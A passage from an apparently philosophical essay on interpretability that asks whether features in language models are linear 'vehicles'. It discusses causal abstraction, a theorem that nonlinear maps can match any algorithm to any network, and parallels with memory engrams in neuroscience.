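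This is evidence that later layers respond to a particular offset, and the model itself supplies the vector. Williams suggests, more speculatively, that a model might calculate the offset from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt and apply it to "Poland". That would show sensitivity to a relation between vectors. But the added vector could instead mean "name the capital", and then the model would not need to compare France with Paris. Sensitivity to offsets also would not establish sensitivity to distances in general, so Williams wants researchers to test each relation separately.

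Success relevance raises a different difficulty for models trained only on text. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest match between how language models arrange colour words and how people perceive the colours. But people use words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models might exploit a match between their activations and patterns of word use, and the match to the colours themselves might be a side effect.

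Whether a direction qualifies as a vehicle depends on the model's task, which determines which answers are correct. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard about it. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the task is to name the capital, but still right if the task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide between such descriptions of the task. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whereas later fine-tuning rewards answers that people prefer.

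Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning for factual accuracy can give internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in restricted domains such as board games. They also warn that what a model represents may not match human concepts. These questions concern what a direction represents more than whether it is a vehicle, since later layers read it in the same way whether it stands for colours or for patterns in the use of colour words. The questions matter less for sentiment, which is at least partly a property of the text itself.

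### Matching any network to any algorithm

It can also be too easy to match a network to an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability research. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each step, swap them between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

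Distributed alignment search, the method that found the most effective sentiment direction, uses linear alignment maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task describes every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
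2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

In the film reviews, for example, a review's style and whether it contains the letter "p" happen to predict its verdict.

| Review | Activations | Contains "p" | Formal | Favourable |
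|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An accomplished and moving film" | (8, −1) | yes | yes | yes |
| "loved it, going again tomorrow" | (0, 5) | no | no | yes |
| "A tedious and derivative film" | (7, −4) | no | yes | no |
| "nope, want my money back" | (−1, 2) | yes | no | no |

An absurd algorithm could check for a "p", check for formal style, and call the review favourable if the two answers are the same. We choose a map that sends each of the four activation vectors to its pair of answers, so that (8, −1) becomes (yes, yes). We then replace the accomplished film's answer about "p" with the tedious film's. The pair becomes (no, yes), which the inverse map converts into (7, −4), and the network gives an unfavourable verdict, as the algorithm does for a formal review with no "p". Every other swap works too, so the algorithm scores 100%, although the network only compares 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2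 with a threshold.

The map works as a lookup table. No linear map could do the same here. After a linear map, the later unit's total is still the sum of one term for the "p" coordinate and one for the style coordinate, so it can't indicate whether the two answers agree. Linear probes could not decode colour in Othello for the same reason.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily maps could learn such matches in practice. They first used small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the expected algorithm matched the first layers well but the third much less well. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A nonlinear map also reached over 80% accuracy in matching the algorithm to a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

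They then gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate step, which records whether the second person mentioned is also the giver. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Much of the match must have come from the map rather than the network, as can happen with a powerful probe.

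### A fact about networks or a restriction on analysts

One response is that researchers need the restriction to linear maps. Without some limit on the map, nearly any network would count as implementing a given algorithm, and saying that it did would explain nothing. Harding similarly requires probes to be linear. She uses them as stand-ins for the way the downstream part of the network decodes information, and she treats linearity as a plausible assumption that evidence could overturn. On this view, researchers who use linear methods mostly report linear vehicles because those methods can't find any others. It would be circular to cite the methods' success as evidence for the hypothesis and then cite the hypothesis to justify the methods.

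The other response is that linearity is a fact about networks, because linear methods can fail, as they did for colour in Othello and for the onion representation in small recurrent networks. Their success also seems to depend on what a network has learned. The 410M Pythia model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the linear map improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't formally justify the intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

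Both responses are partly right. Researchers need to restrict which maps they allow, whatever networks are like, but whether a linear restriction suits a particular feature is an empirical question. The theorem is equally compatible with other restrictions, such as a rule that allows circles and rotations but excludes lookup tables.

Another way to exclude them is to test whether they generalise. The map in the film-review example makes no prediction about a fifth review. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. A nonlinear map that worked for new names would be much better evidence, and it would count against the strong form of the hypothesis if no linear map did as well.

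Elhage and colleagues point out that a unit in the next layer can read a linear feature in one step. This is another reason to prefer linear maps, and it does not depend on researchers' convenience. It is weaker for features that the network uses many layers later, because the layers in between could decode something more complicated.

### Vehicles in brains and in networks

Neuroscientists have a harder time identifying vehicles. Mace's *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* discusses engrams, the changes in the brain that store memories. Some models locate engrams in molecules, others in synapses (the connections between neurons), and others in groups of neurons. Mace distinguishes the problem of deciding which of these candidates is the real vehicle (vehicle disjunctivism) from the problem of drawing the boundaries of any one candidate (vehicle indefinity). For example, if we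 count one more neuron as part of a group, we may have described the same engram more accurately or picked out a different one.

These problems make each other worse. To confirm that something is a vehicle, researchers need to find it again in other brains and with other instruments, which requires knowing what to look for. A looser description, such as the percentage of neurons active in a region, makes the vehicle easier to find again. But it leaves out which neurons are active and what happens at their synapses, so it can't rule out the rival candidates.

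Disjunctivism is a less severe problem in artificial networks. Mace explains that an intervention in the brain changes several things at once, whereas an experimenter can change a language model's activations along one direction and hold everything else in the layer fixed. This makes it straightforward to compare the effects of a unit, a direction and a plane. According to Mace, neuroscientists in practice look for a neural pattern that occurs with the state it is about, reduces the relevant behaviour when blocked, and produces that behaviour when recreated. Probing, removal and steering are the equivalent tests in language models.

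The five methods for finding the sentiment direction gave similar but not identical vectors, and nothing in the model determines how similar two vectors must be to count as the same vehicle, so what counts as one vehicle remains indefinite. Paulo and Belrose had to choose a similarity threshold when they compared dictionaries, just as neuroscientists choose how much to smooth their recordings.

Mace describes both problems as limits on what we know, although she thinks they are serious enough to favour pragmatism about neural vehicles. In artificial networks, some of the indeterminacy would remain even if we knew every activation and weight. We could still describe the greyhound's activations with either of two directions, or rewrite a layer in different coordinates without changing what the network does. A pragmatist can choose whichever description suits the purpose. Someone who thinks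 vehicles are real parts of the network can reply that the choice of description doesn't affect which changes to the activations alter the output.

Mace thinks that much of the explanation lies in a system's causal organisation, and that talk of representation connects this organisation to things outside the system. If that is also true of language models, we can learn how a model judges sentiment by removing the sentiment direction, even if we can't say exactly where that vehicle ends and another begins.
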